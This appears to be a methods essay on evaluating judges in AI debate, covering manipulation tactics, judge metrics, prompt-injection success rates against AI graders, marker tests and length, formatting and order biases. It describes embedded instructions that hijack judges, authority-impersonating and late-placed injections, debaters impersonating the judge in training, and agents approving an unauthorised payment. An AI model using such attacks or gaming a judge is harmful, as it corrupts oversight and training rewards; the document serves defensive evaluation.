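Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Each of the remaining 369 judges read one debate, without seeing the story behind it, and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. They received $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct choice. Of the 369, 72 read a clean debate and 297 read a manipulated one.

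The analysis fits one equation to all the verdicts:

log-odds of choosing Side A = α + βX

Side A speaks first. X is +1 if Side A uses a tactic, −1 if Side B does, and 0 in a clean debate. A positive β means that a side is more likely to win when it uses a tactic. Liu and colleagues estimated α at 0.448 and β at 0.366. Under this model, Side A wins 69.3% of verdicts when it uses a tactic and 52.0% when Side B does. Half of that gap is the 8.6-point shift they report (p = 0.002).

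Only about 75 people judged each tactic, so every interval in the table includes zero and the data can't show which tactic is strongest. The evidence for an effect depends on pooling all four tactics.

The human judges were right about 51% of the time in both clean and manipulated debates. Liu and colleagues' counts imply that accuracy was about 60% when the true side used a tactic and about 43% when the false side did, so anyone who compared only the overall figures would have missed the effect.

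In the clean debates, 70.8% of people chose the side that spoke first, compared with 66.9% when that side used a tactic and 49.7% when its opponent did. Relative to the clean debates, tactics helped the second speaker but not the first. The clean group had only 72 people, so its figure has a standard error of about 5 points, and this asymmetry may be due to chance. The comparison between the two manipulated groups doesn't depend on the clean group, which is a good reason to test tactics on both sides. That comparison supports the claim that verdicts depend on which side uses a tactic, but the evidence that tactics help both speakers equally is much weaker.

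Speaking order seemed to have a larger effect than any tactic. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In clean debates the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues treat the effect of order as free of confounding, but they ran each story in only one order, with the true side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The gap could therefore arise because the two stories in which the true side spoke first were easier, or because the side that spoke first happened to have the more convincing case. Running every story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from these other possible causes.

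The four tactics are also probably not all judge attacks. Jargon is the clearest example of one, since it changes only how the facts and reasons sound. Anchoring also keeps the facts but changes their emphasis. The verbose speeches, however, added a relevant reason with supporting facts, which could properly influence a judge. A fallacy about the case is a bad argument that an opponent can answer, although nobody did because the speeches were fixed. The 8.6 points therefore combine manipulation with some ordinary argument, good and bad.

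After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased debating. In manipulated debates, 55% said they had, compared with 49% in clean debates. Only 30% of people in manipulated debates correctly identified the side using the tactic. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a tactic may help people resist it, or people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. Those who identified the side were about as accurate as the rest (52% against 51%), which is unsurprising because discounting a tactic helps accuracy when the false side used it and hurts accuracy when the true side did.

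How far the result applies elsewhere is uncertain because the judges were people and the tactics were scripted. All the verdicts also came from four stories, so the confidence interval reflects differences among readers far better than differences among stories.

### The AI judges in the same study

Liu and colleagues published but did not analyse the verdicts of the six AI judges that had screened their manipulated debates. The judges were right in 13 of 24 verdicts on clean debates (54%). They were right in 150 of 192 verdicts when the true side used a manipulative tactic (78%), and in 53 of 192 when the false side did (28%). Their average accuracy on manipulated debates was 53%, almost the same as on clean ones.

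Half the gap is 25 points, about three times the shift among people. Each manipulated debate was required to change at least one of these judges' verdicts, which guaranteed much of the gap, so the comparison does not show that AI judges are three times as easy to manipulate. If every debate had changed exactly one verdict, the minimum, the judges would have been right in 136 verdicts (71%) when the true side used a tactic and 72 (38%) when the false side did. Of the 97 verdicts that changed, the requirement guaranteed 64.

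Chance could also have helped debates to pass. Suppose that a tactic has no effect, three judges initially favour each side, and each verdict has a 10% chance of changing at random. The rule required at least one judge to move toward the side using the tactic and none to move away, which would happen about 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues regenerated failed debates until they passed, so even a useless tactic could have passed after a few attempts.

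The differences among the AI judges are more informative, because the rule did not specify which judge had to be swayed. For each judge, 32 of the 64 manipulated debates used a tactic on behalf of the side it had originally rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 4 of these, GPT-5.4 in 23 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 24. Even this comparison is rough. Each judge read the clean version of each story only once, so a single chance verdict would distort the comparison for all 16 manipulated versions of that story. Resistance also differs from accuracy, since Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the wrong suspect in two of the four clean debates and usually kept that verdict when the true side used a tactic.

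Screening attacks for strength is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a capable adversary could do. The evaluator should then select attacks using one set of questions and measure their effect on another, keeping every result from the second set. Otherwise, the same chance variation that got an attack selected also counts as evidence that it works.

### Measures for debates between a proposer and a critic

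After a critic challenges a proposer's answer, the judge accepts or rejects the answer. A correct answer is a true positive (TP) if the judge accepts it and a false negative (FN) if the judge rejects it. A wrong answer is a false positive (FP) if accepted and a true negative (TN) if rejected. Evaluators compute several measures from the counts of these four outcomes.

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, (TP + TN) divided by the total. The judge rejects correct answers at a rate of FN / (TP + FN) and accepts wrong answers at a rate of FP / (FP + TN). The accuracy of the proposer's answers is (TP + FN) divided by the total, which does not depend on the judge's verdicts.

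Judge MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A value of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. If the judge always gives the same verdict, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the value is 0 by convention.

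Suppose a proposer gives 200 answers, of which 120 are correct. The judge rules on each answer twice, first after an ordinary debate and then after a debate in which the critic attacks the judge.

| | Without attack | After the critic's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 100 | 50 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 64 | 76 |
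| Judge accuracy | 82% | 63% |
| Rate of rejecting correct answers | 17% | 58% |
| Rate of accepting wrong answers | 20% | 5% |
| Accuracy of the proposer's answers | 60% | 60% |
| Judge MCC | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Without the attack, the MCC is (100 × 64 − 16 × 20) / √(116 × 120 × 80 × 84), which is 6,080 / 9,672, or 0.63. After the attack, it is (50 × 76 − 4 × 70) / √(54 × 120 × 80 × 146), which is 3,520 / 8,700, or 0.40.

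The critic's attack shows up most clearly in how often the judge rejects correct answers, which more than triples. The rate of accepting wrong answers falls from 20% to 5%, so an evaluator who measured only that rate would think the critic had helped. An attack by the proposer would instead make the judge accept more wrong answers and reject fewer correct ones. An evaluator should therefore measure both rates and test attacks by the proposer and the critic separately.

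A useful critic produces a different pattern. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, three of the five pairs of debater and judge models did better with debate than with consultancy. In those three, the critic cut the rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 points, while the rate of rejecting correct ones stayed roughly the same. The paper treats accepting wrong answers as the more serious error in training because it rewards flawed work, whereas rejecting correct answers only withholds reward from good work. That seems right for occasional mistakes, but when a critic causes the rejections by attacking the judge, each one also rewards the critic for its attack.

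Accuracy falls in the worked example partly because most of the answers are correct, so the critic has more right verdicts to overturn than wrong ones to fix. If only about 26% of the answers had been correct, the same change in the two error rates would have left judge accuracy unchanged at 81%. The problem is again that average accuracy combines debates where the critic is on the true side with debates where it is on the false side.

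Accuracy can also be high for a judge that barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. If 90% of a proposer's answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its MCC is 0. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids this problem by using another measure, macro-F1. The F1 score for correct answers is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). For wrong answers, TN replaces TP. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. In the worked example, macro-F1 falls from 0.81 to 0.62.

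The accuracy of the proposer's answers matters most to anyone who will use the trained model without a debate. In the worked example, accuracy can't be used to detect the attack, because the answers are the same in both conditions. It could also rise during training while a critic is manipulating the judge. After the attack, the judge still accepts 42% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so the proposer still gets more reward for being right, though the advantage has shrunk from 63 percentage points to 37.

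Kenton and colleagues chose MCC because it uses all four counts, responds to both kinds of error and depends less than accuracy on the balance between correct and wrong answers. They define reward hacking as a fall in judge MCC during training (see the section on training). But MCC still depends somewhat on that balance. Suppose the proposer improves until 180 of its 200 answers are correct, while the judge still rejects one correct answer in six and accepts one wrong answer in five. The counts are then 150 true positives, 30 false negatives, 4 false positives and 16 true negatives. Judge accuracy rises slightly to 83%, but MCC drops from 0.63 to 0.45 even though neither error rate has changed. A falling MCC is therefore good evidence of judge hacking only if at least one of the two error rates is also rising.

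## Testing instructions addressed to the judge

An embedded instruction is the easiest judge attack to add to a matched debate, because it can be a single sentence unrelated to the question. Researchers have measured how such sentences affect AI graders many times, but hardly ever in a debate.

### Why a judge may obey a speech

An AI judge receives its own instructions, the question and the speeches as one stream of text. Labels mark who wrote each part, but nothing forces the model to treat a debater's speech only as material to assess. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) contrast language models with ordinary computers, whose processors can mark regions of memory as data that must never run as a program.

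In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside the models for the cause. (Prompt injection means embedding instructions in text that a model reads.) They trained simple classifiers to identify a passage's label from a model's internal activity, using the same passages under every label so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then gave one open model a conversation in which every passage carried the user's label. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's reasoning and only 2% that it was the user's words, so the model was identifying the source by the text's style despite the label. In 1,000 attempts to make AI agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion about who was speaking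 to 70% where they found the most.

A debater's name above a speech may therefore protect the judge very little if the speech sounds like whoever gave the judge its task.

### What tests on single answers have found

Most of the evidence comes from AI models that grade one submission or choose between several. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 studies of the security of AI judges. The attacks it describes targeted judges from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates apply to older models.

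Maloyan and Namiot tested several kinds of prompt injection in 2025. On average, the attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on open models and 27% to 44% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The highest rate was 73.8%, on the small open model Gemma-3-4B. Attacks that altered the judge's own instructions succeeded 15 percentage points more often on average than attacks placed in the submitted text, but a debater cannot alter those instructions. In 2024, Shi and colleagues achieved average success rates of 89% to 99% on four open models with automatically optimised text, compared with about 40% for the best hand-written attack. Text they optimised on Llama 3 8B also succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-4, so a debater may not need access to the judge to prepare an attack.

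A judge's robustness also depends on its prompt template, the fixed text that tells the judge its task and frames what it reads. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, ran 15 attacks on a range of judges and varied the template. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, the choice of template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. All the templates were clear and well structured, so an evaluator can't identify a safe one by reading it. An attack's success rate applies to a judge with a particular template, so an evaluator who rewrites the template has to measure it again.

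It is unclear how much a judge's ability to work out the answer itself protects it from attack. Li, Xu and colleagues found that judges were harder to attack on mathematics and logic than on translation. But in *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that instructions placed in a PDF could change models' answers to sums as simple as 1 + 2.

Four sources from 2026 cover newer models. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues had 12 models score 898 conference papers with and without a hidden instruction. They counted how often the score rose among papers that had first scored below 8 out of 10. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues used long documents for four tasks: rating papers, screening CVs, approving code and summarising email. They counted how often the output met the attacker's goal. The other two sources cover tasks other than judging. *When the Spec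 Sheet Lies* tested models that produce compliance documents, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a public competition to hijack AI agents.

| Source | Model | Success of embedded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Xiong and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 76% |
| Li, Xiong and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 10% |
| Li, Xiong and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 9.5% |
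| *LongPIBench* | Qwen3.5-9B | 98% (10% with no attack) |
| *LongPIBench* | GPT-5.6 | 61% (8% with no attack) |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% per attempt |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% per attempt |

Some recent models resist much better than others, but the kind of instruction matters about as much as the model. The *LongPIBench* figures in the table are for instructions that claim to come from someone in authority. When GPT-4.1 summarised email, these instructions succeeded 68% of the time, while the other hand-written kinds succeeded at most 2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 never obeyed a direct override, and three other kinds of attack succeeded against it at most 5% of the time. Its average was 10.7%, so some other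 kind of attack must have succeeded far more often. An evaluator who tests only direct overrides could easily conclude that a vulnerable judge is safe.

The low figures are also hard to interpret. Li, Xiong and colleagues selected papers with low first scores and counted only increases, so some of the 9.5% for GPT-5.4 could be ordinary variation in scoring. To check, they would have needed to test a harmless sentence in the same place. Even a truly low rate may not be enough when attackers can keep trying. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, but entrants still got it to perform 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once. If debaters attacked a judge 10,000 times during training with a success rate of 0.5%, about 50 attacks would earn a reward.

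### What changes in a debate

In the threat model of Li, Xu and colleagues, the attacker cannot see rival submissions, and nobody replies. The most important difference in debate is that an opponent may see the instruction and tell the judge to disregard it. A debater who speaks later can also adapt an instruction to the other side's case, and one who speaks last can add an instruction that nobody has a chance to flag.

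An instruction may also be more likely to work when it comes late. With Gemini 3 Flash, Li, Xiong and colleagues found that an instruction at the end of a paper raised 91% of low scores, compared with 73% for one at the beginning. In the code-approval task of *LongPIBench*, moving the instruction from the first line to the last raised the attack's success rate from 53% to 87%. If debate judges react in the same way, the closing speech is the most dangerous place for an instruction.

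Debate transcripts are also longer than most single answers. Liu, Jia and colleagues used long documents to test a model that its developers had trained to resist embedded instructions. Attacks on this model had almost never succeeded in earlier benchmarks with short texts, but they succeeded 78% of the time on average in the long documents. Length alone may not explain the difference, because the 78% figure appears to come from the attack that imitates an authority. A debate of six 150-word speeches is much shorter than these documents, but a debate about a large program could be as long. The evaluator should therefore test the judge on transcripts as long as those it will read in use.

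Both debaters can also give the judge instructions. Two opposite orders might cancel out, or the judge might follow the later one, in which case the attack would favor whoever speaks last. The form of the verdict may also matter. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Raina and colleagues found it easier to inflate absolute scores than to sway comparisons between two texts. The judge may therefore be easier to manipulate when it accepts or rejects one proposer's answer than when it compares two debaters.

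No published experiment seems to have let two opposing debaters give the judge orders and then measured the effect on its verdicts. The prompts in existing studies mostly don't address the possibility. Carro and colleagues prohibited their debaters from conceding but set no rule about giving the judge orders. In the version of their game without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the proposer might cite results that do not exist, but they did not tell it how to handle commands. This kind of attack can occur in practice, since some proposers learned to impersonate the judge during training (see the section on training).

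The closest experiment involves a cooperative kind of debate. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, after which a coordinating model gave the final answer. They ran each task with and without an attack and divided the attack's success rate in the debate by its success rate on a single agent. A ratio below 1 means that debate weakens the attack. When they planted false documents to make the agents answer factual questions wrongly, the ratio was 0.74. When they hid instructions in files and emails that the agents used for office tasks, debate made the attack more successful in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one of these cases, two of the five agents initially recommended a payment nobody had authorised. After the discussion all five supported it and the system sent the money, which the single agent had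 not done.

These agents were not rewarded for exposing each other, so the result does not show that instructions would spread in a zero-sum debate. It does show that more discussion does not in itself protect against them. The same experiment also had three of the five agents collude to argue for the same wrong answer, which overturned 28.3% of previously correct answers with GPT-4o and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. But the colluding agents used false answers instead of commands, so the improvement is little evidence of whether a GPT-6 Astra judge would obey a command in a speech.

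Results from single answers are good evidence that a particular model can mistake submitted text for an order, and they suggest which kinds of instruction and which positions to try first. They don't show how often the attack would succeed in debate, where the rate could be lower because an opponent objects or higher because the attacker can choose when to insert the instruction.

### Using a harmless marker

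If speeches reach the judge as free text, an evaluator should include embedded instructions in the test unless a tested filter will remove them. The evaluator should test these instructions in a separate condition so that they don't hide the effects of length or flattery.

The evaluator can first test whether the judge follows inserted requests that have nothing to do with the verdict. Zverev and colleagues built a test of 9,160 items, each consisting of a task, some text to process, a simple request to insert and a "witness" word that will be in the answer if the model carries out the request. In one item, the model has to decide whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the inserted request is to say what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains "murder", the model has followed the request. The witness word does not appear in the request, so a model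 can quote the request without failing.

In a debate, the evaluator adds such a request to one speech and looks for the word in the judge's written reasons. The judge may also fail to produce the word because it can't answer or because the format leaves no room. Zverev and colleagues controlled for this by putting the same request in the model's own instructions, where it ought to obey. Their separation score is:

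separation = (items where the word appears only when the request is in the instructions) / (all items where the word appears when the request is in the instructions)

Suppose a judge produces the word in 190 of 200 debates when the request is in its own instructions. In 38 of those 190, it also produces the word when the request is in a speech. It ignores the request in the speech in the other 152, so its separation score is 152/190, or 80%. A run without any request confirms that the word does not appear by chance.

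Wording can have a large effect on this score. When Zverev and colleagues marked off the data and told GPT-4 never to follow instructions in it, the model's separation score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%. GPT-4 had helped to write the test items, which may have given it an advantage, and Gemma-7B did not improve at all. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to run the marker test with the exact template the judge will use. Adding a request for written reasons to a template that asks only for a verdict could change the judge's behaviour.

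A marker is also better than a familiar attack for testing whether the judge perceives who is speaking. Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist an attack either for that reason or because it recognises the attack from training. The second kind of resistance may fail against a new attack. A request about crows resembles no known attack, so a judge that ignores it probably does so because it recognises that the request comes from a debater.

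However, a judge that answers a harmless question might still refuse to let a command decide its verdict. The marker shows that commands in a speech can influence the judge, so the evaluator has to measure separately whether they change who wins.

### Measuring the effect on verdicts

To measure how much an instruction addressed to the judge affects its decisions, the evaluator takes matched debates, adds an instruction to decide for one side, and repeats the test for the other side. The test also needs two comparison versions, one with a neutral remark and one in which the debater only asserts that its answer is right. Suppose a side wins 50% of debates with the neutral remark, 54% with the assertion and 70% with the instruction. The assertion accounts for 4 points of the 20-point increase, and phrasing it as an order accounts for the other 16.

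When debaters write their own speeches, the evaluator has to sort the attacks afterwards. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes instruction attacks, which give the judge a direct command, from content attacks. A speech can contain both, so the evaluator should record each type separately. If an AI model does the sorting, the instructions in the transcripts may mislead it too, so a person should check a sample of its classifications.

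Finally, the evaluator needs to test whether an opponent's warning helps. In one version of the debate, the opponent replies to the instruction, and in the other, a neutral remark of the same length replaces its warning. If the instruction raises the attacker's win rate from 50% to 70% without the warning, but only to 58% with it, the warning has removed 12 of the 20 points gained. The evaluator can also calculate the ratio from *MADBench* by using the same instruction in a consultancy, where nobody can object. If the instruction overturns 20% of correct verdicts in consultancy and 12% in debate, the ratio is 12/20, or 0.6.

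A warning is itself a message to the judge about how to treat a speech, and a dishonest debater can give one when there is nothing to warn about. The evaluator should therefore add false warnings to some clean debates. If the accused side's win rate falls from 50% to 44%, false warnings work as an attack on the judge, with an effect of 6 percentage points. The evaluator should also compare warnings that describe the instruction with warnings that quote it, since quoting shows the judge the instruction a second time.

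A true warning that a debater has given the judge an instruction can also do harm if the judge punishes that debater by rejecting a correct answer. Accuracy would then be lower when the debater defending the correct answer gives the instruction and the opponent points it out.

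## Testing length, formatting and speaking order

An AI judge that ignores every instruction in a speech may still favour the longer speech, the neatly formatted one or the one it reads last. Padding and decorative formatting are attacks on the judge when they win votes without adding a reason. The designer usually sets the speaking order, but a debater who speaks last can save its boldest claims for that speech, when nobody can answer them. Length, formatting and order can also distort test results when nobody is attacking the judge, so it makes sense to measure their effects early.

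### From chat assistants to debates

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked whether AI models could replace people in comparing chat assistants. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, producing pairs of answers of similar quality. They then showed each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was harsh, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.

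Part of the effect came from the assistants' names. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs, apparently because it was labelled "Assistant A". After the researchers renamed the assistants, it favoured the first answer in 11% of pairs and the second in 29%. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that the words used to label the two sides of a debate also swayed GPT-3.5's verdicts. An evaluator should therefore swap the labels separately from the speaking order.

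To test the effect of length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports both biases in debate. Two AI debaters with access to a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who couldn't see the story chose between the answers. The debaters wrote three rounds of speeches simultaneously, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. AI judges were right 76% of the time after these debates, 54% after consultancies, and 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers.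 For human judges, the figures were 88%, 78% and 60%.

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their AI judges. The judges favoured longer arguments, even when they were weaker, and favoured answers in certain positions. They were also overconfident, and they sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, although they had been instructed not to.

The researchers noticed the length bias when a method of revising speeches raised the debaters' win rate but also made the speeches much longer, so they couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved. They ran a tournament on 291 questions between versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and the debaters' ratings rose with the word count. After that, they asked for 100 words, drew three candidates for every speech they needed and rejected any outside 70 to 150 words. When too few candidates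 passed, they cut the overlong ones to fit. Consultants could write 300 words a turn, so every transcript had the same maximum of 900 words and debate could not beat consultancy just by giving the judge more to read.

Khan and colleagues accounted for order by having the AI judge read every debate twice, with the two answers and their speeches swapped between positions A and B. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias, and human judges had very little. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when its verdict depended on the order, but it sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident, so high confidence is not a good reason to skip the second reading.

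### Which judges favour what

By 2025, some judges favored longer answers and others favored shorter ones. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five models that were current in mid-2025. The padding test used 50 pairs, each with a short answer and an expanded version meant to add no new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so 0 means no preference. The formatting test compared answers in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) with the same content in plain prose, using the same scoring method. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on about 200 adversarial items, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

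| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, both orders with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Llama and the two Gemini models rewarded padding, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Claude may have penalised it, but its score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. So the judges that rewarded padding could still recognise a more complete answer.

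These scores changed with the judge's prompt. When Soumik required step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. The judge should therefore be retested whenever its prompt changes, as with embedded instructions.

Formatting had the largest effect on every judge except Llama, which favoured padding slightly more. Markdown may be easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, whereas four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two readers are very few, and they agreed with each other on barely more than half of the pairs, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously. It matters particularly for technical debates, because Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time on mathematics questions, while their preference on creative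 writing was weak or absent.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge), which seems to contradict the padding result. However, they used ordinary chat model answers, in which length and quality vary together. A judge could reward filler in some answers and punish rambling in others and still show no correlation overall. Soumik added filler deliberately, which is closer to what a debater would do to win, so the near-zero correlations are not enough to show that a judge is suitable for debate.

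More recent judges may penalize padding instead of rewarding it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the researchers padded the better of two answers, all five models switched their verdicts away from it in at least 5 more cases per 100 than chance would explain. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge in the same study, rewarded padding.

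Lukassen and colleagues adapted a benchmark that pads only the worse answers. If they had done the same, the judge's bias against padding would have looked like good judgment. In a matched debate, the evaluator avoids this mistake by padding each side in turn. A debater gains nothing by padding its arguments if the judge penalizes padding, but an honest debater that repeats itself may lose even with the right answer.

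Results vary so much between models, prompts and methods that a published score for one judge does little to predict another's. Evaluators therefore have to measure the judge they intend to use.

### Controlling length without removing argument

Equal word limits are the easiest control to apply, and they work in live debates as well as in tests. But speeches can still differ in length, since the word range Khan and colleagues set let one debater write more than twice as much as the other. A debater can also pad a speech within the limit by repeating itself.

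Limits can also cut honest argument. Suppose a critic claims in 12 words that a program fails on empty input, and the proposer needs 150 words to trace the code and show that it doesn't. Under a 150-word limit, the critic has room for several more such claims, but the proposer can answer only one. Equal limits favour the side that needs fewer words per point, which may be the side that is wrong. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. An evaluator can run the same questions with limits of 150 and 300 words. If the judge is more accurate at 300, the 150-word limit was probably cutting useful argument.

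A padding control is only a test, so it removes nothing from live debates. The evaluator makes matched debates by restating one side's points at greater length. If the padding contains no new reason, any shift toward the padded side is an effect of length alone. Someone should check the padding for new reasons and count the words, because in 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs the supposed expansion was shorter than the original.

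The neutral control, which replaces genuine argument with filler, is also useful here because a judge that reacts neither to padding nor to the loss of a reason may be ignoring the speeches.

Length-adjusted scoring works after the verdicts are in. Soumik credits Dubois and colleagues with introducing a correction of this kind in 2024. A simple version for debate fits this equation:

log-odds that A wins = α + βL

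L is how many hundreds of words longer A's speeches are than B's. The evaluator then sets L to 0 to estimate how often A would have won with speeches of equal length.

The adjusted win rate depends on how the evaluator estimates β, the amount that 100 extra words add to the log-odds of winning. Suppose A wins 60% of debates, a log-odds of 0.405, and always writes 100 words more than B. If padding tests show that 100 words of filler add 0.2 to the log-odds, A's adjusted log-odds are 0.205, or a win rate of 55%. If the evaluator instead estimates β from ordinary debates and gets 0.4, the adjusted win rate is 50%. The estimate from padding tests is safer because longer speeches in ordinary debates often contain more reasons, so adjusting with the larger β also removes credit for good argument.

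If the length-adjusted score is used as a training reward, correcting too much for length rewards debaters for leaving out reasons, while correcting too little still rewards padding. Critics have learned to be verbose in training (see the section on training).

To keep formatting from influencing the judge, software can convert every speech to plain text before the judge reads it. This works for debates about a story, but it can make code, equations and tables hard to follow. In technical debates, both sides can use a common template, which removes less formatting. Relying on the judge's prompt is a weaker option. In Soumik's tests, a prompt for step-by-step analysis reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown only from 0.76 to 0.60, and the same prompt made GPT-4o reward padding.

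### Estimating an order effect

Suppose side A wins 70% of debates when it speaks first and 40% when it speaks second. With A defending the same answers in both conditions, the calculation is:

- average win rate: (70 + 40) / 2 = 55%
- order effect: (70 − 40) / 2 = 15 points each way

Speaking first raises A's win rate 15 points above its average, and speaking second lowers it 15 points below. B wins every debate that A loses, so it wins 60% of debates when it speaks first and 30% when it speaks second, which is also 15 points above and below its average of 45%. Overall, the side that speaks first wins 65% of debates.

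If the true side always speaks first, the evaluator will report an accuracy of 70% instead of the 55% it would find with a balanced speaking order. Lukassen and colleagues found this flaw in the benchmark they were adapting, which always showed the better answer first. A judge that favoured the first position would have looked accurate, so they shuffled the order.

Comparing individual verdicts gives more information than comparing the two win rates. Suppose that reversing the order changes the verdict in 25 of 100 debates. In 20 of them the judge picked the first speaker both times, and in 5 it picked the second speaker both times. The order effect is (20 − 5) / 2, or 7.5 points. But some of the 25 changes are due to chance. If the judge changes 10 verdicts when it rereads the unchanged transcripts, reversing the order accounts for only about 15 changes. Lukassen and colleagues call this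 difference the excess. It was at most 6 per 100 debates for the 2026 language models they tested, and 37 and 21 for the two judges from 2024.

That large improvement does not extend to all new judges. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text, so they are cheap to run and attractive for training runs that need many verdicts. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 per 100, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. Under a position swap and several other changes, the typical model also kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of prompts. A developer who uses the probability as the reward would be rewarding position in those cases too.

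Repeating the test in a single order cannot reveal position bias. In Norman and colleagues' study, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts on repeated readings, yet it favored answers in one position about 69% of the time. The imbalance also varied between models from the same company, from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Question difficulty also affects how consistent a judge is when the order is swapped. Llama 3.3 70B changed about 8% of its verdicts on a benchmark of general chat questions and 25% on a harder one, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on the harder one. Norman and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning for several models, which might do better with it on.

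Evaluators also shouldn't test for position bias with two identical speeches. Zheng and colleagues' judges always called a tie when two answers were identical, but still favoured the first when the answers were only similar. Soumik tested five judges with identical answers and concluded that position bias was negligible in all of them. In Soumik's own data on ordinary answers, however, GPT-4o declared a tie in 4% of comparisons when it read one order. The figure rose to 21% when Soumik counted a disagreement between the two orders as a tie, so order clearly influenced many of those verdicts.

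This way of handling disagreements explains the last column of the table. Zheng and colleagues had proposed it as a cautious rule, under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and otherwise the two answers tie. The rule is sensible when two answers may be equally good. On the adversarial items, one answer was always better, so every tie counted as an error, and accuracy fell significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama. The same would happen in a debate between a true answer and a false one.

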